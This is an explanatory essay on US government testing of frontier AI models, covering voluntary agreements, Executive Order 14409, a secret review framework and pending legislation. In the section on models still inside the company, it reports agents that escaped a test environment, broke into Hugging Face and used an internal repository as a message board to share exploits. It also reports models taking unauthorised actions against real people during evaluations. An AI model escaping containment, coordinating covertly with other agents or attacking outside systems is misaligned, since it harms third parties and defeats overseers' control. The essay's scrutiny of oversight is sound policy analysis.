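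The ChatGPT Agent case supports the companies' view. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, it would have dismissed two flaws that turned out to be dangerous together. The institutes had similarly written in 2024 that longer testing with more resources would allow firmer conclusions.

Nobody has compared a short test with a long one on the same system. The 2025 testers had more time than the 2024 testers, but they also had more inside information and a different task, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The information might matter more than the time, in which case a short test with full access could find a good deal.

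Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer ongoing testing, since it need not delay a launch. But it can't replace testing before release, because attackers will have had a month to exploit a dangerous flaw that testers find a month after launch. The two work well together, as when CAISI's early look at ChatGPT Agent prepared it to attack the released product.

### Findings on American models in 2026

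CAISI's most informative public findings on an American model in 2026 are in the short summaries of its tests that OpenAI included in the GPT-5.5 system card in April. This reversed the 2024 arrangement, in which the government published its results on o1 and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned the tests but not the findings.

OpenAI gave CAISI two versions of GPT-5.5, one representative of the model it planned to launch and one that refused fewer requests. CAISI worked with other parts of the government to examine whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no sign of a broad increase in this ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. This is mildly reassuring about the trend, but GPT-5 might already have been useful to an expert.

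GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. Specialists who worked with it directly saw only a marginal improvement over the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI published no scores from CAISI, so readers can't tell how capable CAISI found the model to be, only how it compared with its predecessors.

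UK AISI's results in the same system card are much more specific. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of its expert-level hacking tasks within five attempts, with a wide margin of error. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defences, and the attacker started from inside it. The results still show clear progress since 2024, when the best models solved fewer than half of UK AISI's apprentice-level challenges, although the tasks were not the same.

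The evaluations that CAISI itself has published in 2026 cover Chinese models. In April, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. NIST's list of updates also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. These reports use American models for comparison. They show that American models are ahead, but not how well those models' safeguards work.

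The public has therefore come to rely largely on UK AISI for detailed government findings on American models. That source may become less dependable too. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI could test them.

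## Whether voluntary agreements can constrain developers

Every fix that followed CAISI's testing was voluntary, and critics object that the whole arrangement is too. A developer can decline to sign an agreement. If it signs, it can still withhold a particular model, or provide one for only a few days with its safeguards on. It can also ignore the testers' findings or leave the agreement. CAISI cannot delay a release or impose a penalty in any of these cases.

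No developer is publicly known to have refused CAISI a model, ignored a serious finding or left an agreement. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the agreements are secret and CAISI has stopped publishing results on American models. Outsiders would probably learn of a refusal only from a leak.

### The criticism and the replies

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes his complaint that the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. A voluntary agreement doesn't change a company's incentive to release a model before fixing a problem. Holding the model back costs the company money and may lose it customers to a rival that doesn't wait,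 while much of the harm from releasing it falls on other people.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, wants Congress to make government review compulsory. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, expects that "Big Tech will still try to cut corners", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence about AI in place of "institutional faith". CAISI's testers can examine the models directly, but the public has to trust their results.

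Voluntary access has led developers to fix flaws. OpenAI repaired those in ChatGPT Agent within a business day, and Anthropic restructured its filters. Developers do act on findings when a fix is manageable and the flaw could hurt their customers or reputation. However, neither company reported postponing a launch. A finding that would delay a developer by months, and perhaps let a rival overtake it, would be a much harder test, and no such case is public.

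Another reply is that cooperation gets testers deeper access than compulsion would. Anthropic, for instance, shared internal documents on its safeguards, while a company acting under a court order might hand over only the model. But compulsory oversight can also provide deep access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, though this requires a specific law and a large staff, and CAISI has neither.

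The administration's main worry is that rules would slow American companies down. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that Cairncross, who holds that post, warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry to counter China. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. A fixed test of a few weeks would use up little of a lead that size, while an approval process with no deadline could use up all of it.

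### Models that are still inside the company

CAISI's known agreements centre on a model's release, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an unreleased model was partly responsible. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes an agent that escaped a testing environment.

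The trouble had started about two months earlier, in early May. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays an account that two OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference. Agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

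A test shortly before release would have come too late. No known term of CAISI's agreements gives it access to models in training or to logs of what a company's agents do. Even in an ordinary launch, a company's staff may use the model before outside testing ends, as happened with GPT-5.

Earlier access would not necessarily have prevented the break-in either. It happened during an evaluation, and was partly due to how OpenAI had contained the test. Government testers can make similar mistakes. UK AISI reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own July evaluations, for which it had enabled internet access and disabled some safeguards. To catch this kind of problem, an inspector would have to examine containment and read logs continuously, which is different work from evaluating a finished model.

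### Executive Order 14409

The administration responded to the new hacking abilities with another voluntary scheme and put a different agency in charge of it. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gives officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first is a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but has weak cyber capabilities.

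The second is a framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order's wording, the government may get access more than 30 days before public release if the company launches in stages, although WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the access as coming 30 days before public release.

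Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the section as authority for a licensing system, though it doesn't prevent Congress from creating one. The order contains no penalty for a developer that doesn't participate.

Trump had shelved an earlier version less than two weeks before, but aides persuaded him that he could not put off a framework indefinitely. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter period as the AI industry's "latest victory". The other notable change added the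 commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafters had to consult.

That addition is the order's closest link to CAISI, which it never names. The commerce secretary takes part through the director of NIST, who advises on the design of the benchmark and the framework but is not among the officials the NSA director must consult about a particular model. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence. A practical reason for choosing the NSA is that it has secret knowledge of hacking, while CAISI may lead only unclassified evaluations. The order does not change CAISI's own agreements, so a developer may now go through two voluntary reviews. CAISI's is broader because it also covers biology and chemistry.

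### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and presented it to leading developers at the White House on 4 August. The companies at the meeting agreed to it. The White House had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

Nolan gathered some of the framework's contents from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". It calls for companies to provide versions close to launch, so it would not have covered the early stages of the Hugging Face episode. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs access and restricts the company's own employees. This would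 restrict internal use for up to 30 days near the end of development.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework's text published.

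Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) sets out the nonprofit's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that officials now decide whose models may be released and who may use them, without any legislation authorizing this. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first batch of records was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government withheld another 30 records in full on 30 October, although it had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

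Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary on a small news site, describes the government's list of the withheld records, which includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and 28 messages to AI companies. The messages identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The earliest message dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was ready.

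Officials have been approving early customers for at least one model, which supports half of Allen's argument. The other half is that officials also choose which companies may release a model at all. The available evidence does not establish that claim, and the claim conflicts with section 3(c). It is unclear what would happen to a company that gave its model to a customer the government had not approved.

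Critics disagree about whether this scheme is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed CAISI's creation, said of the framework that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Both criticisms could be right, because a secret scheme can put pressure on a company that needs the government's goodwill while giving the public no assurance about safety.

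### Pressure without a legal duty

Some of that pressure comes from companies' fear of harsher measures. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that in May 2026, before the order, sources at leading AI companies said they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The threat of such steps gives CAISI some leverage, but only while it is believable, and a president who opposes legislation and signs section 3(c) makes it less believable.

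Federal contracts are a more concrete source of pressure. TechTarget doubts whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to the government or want to. Allen accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how their technology could be used, and cites Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon over being labelled a supply-chain risk. A government that can punish a company this way can probably get a model for testing. But it may use the same power for purposes unrelated to safety, and a company with few federal customers has less to fear.

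The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the order to become almost a requirement. Companies that do not take part may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation once their peers do. Widespread participation could also create a "standard of care", the level of caution that the law expects of a reasonable company. If nearly every frontier developer submits its models for review and one does not, a person harmed by that developer's models could cite the omission as evidence of carelessness. They could make this argument only after the harm, and would still have to show that a review would have made a difference.

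A company can also get into legal trouble by breaking a public promise, since consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, urges companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. CAISI's agreements are weak in this respect because their terms are secret, so outsiders cannot hold a company to them.

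Companies may also face lawsuits that don't depend on any promise. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California law against computer fraud. A large judgment could do more to change how developers contain their agents than an agreement with CAISI could, though it would come long after the event.

### The September accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, independent outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it.

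The signers are not the same companies that work with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign, while Meta and Nvidia signed but have no known agreement with CAISI.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but sees open questions. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in strict rules about who may do them. Her question is still a good one, because each developer will hire its own auditor.

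On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

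Even so, the public can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, and it can check less than that about any agreement with CAISI. The deadlines came out of a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence. Stan does not name anyone from CAISI among the officials who attended.

### Rules that would bind

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not require government testing or let the state block a release, but it can make a voluntary promise enforceable.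 If a developer wrote CAISI testing into its framework, it would have to go through with the testing or publicly change the framework. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will matter well beyond the state.

Bills in Congress have differed on whether testing should be mandatory. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 would have established US AISI in statute, making it harder for a president to close or redirect the office, but it would have kept testing voluntary and placed no obligations on developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. The newer, bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put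 oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests, makes the most demanding of these proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing of frontier developers, and for government power to block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Another of his principles is listed by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, as "embedded evaluators with employee-like access". It is the most directly relevant to the Hugging Face case, since such evaluators could watch models that the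 company did not yet plan to release.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. A developer can evidently restrain itself without a law, but it also decides when to end that restraint.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Amodei aims the rules at frontier developers, so they would spare most small companies but could still burden a newcomer close to the frontier. The objection also applies to the August framework, whose terms the largest developers know and their smaller rivals do not.

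Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda in January. It also expects lawmakers to ask how changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its independence. Lawmakers can subpoena the agreements and the unpublished test results. Passing a testing law is harder while Trump opposes legislation, because the Democrats' 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, by WilmerHale's count, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.
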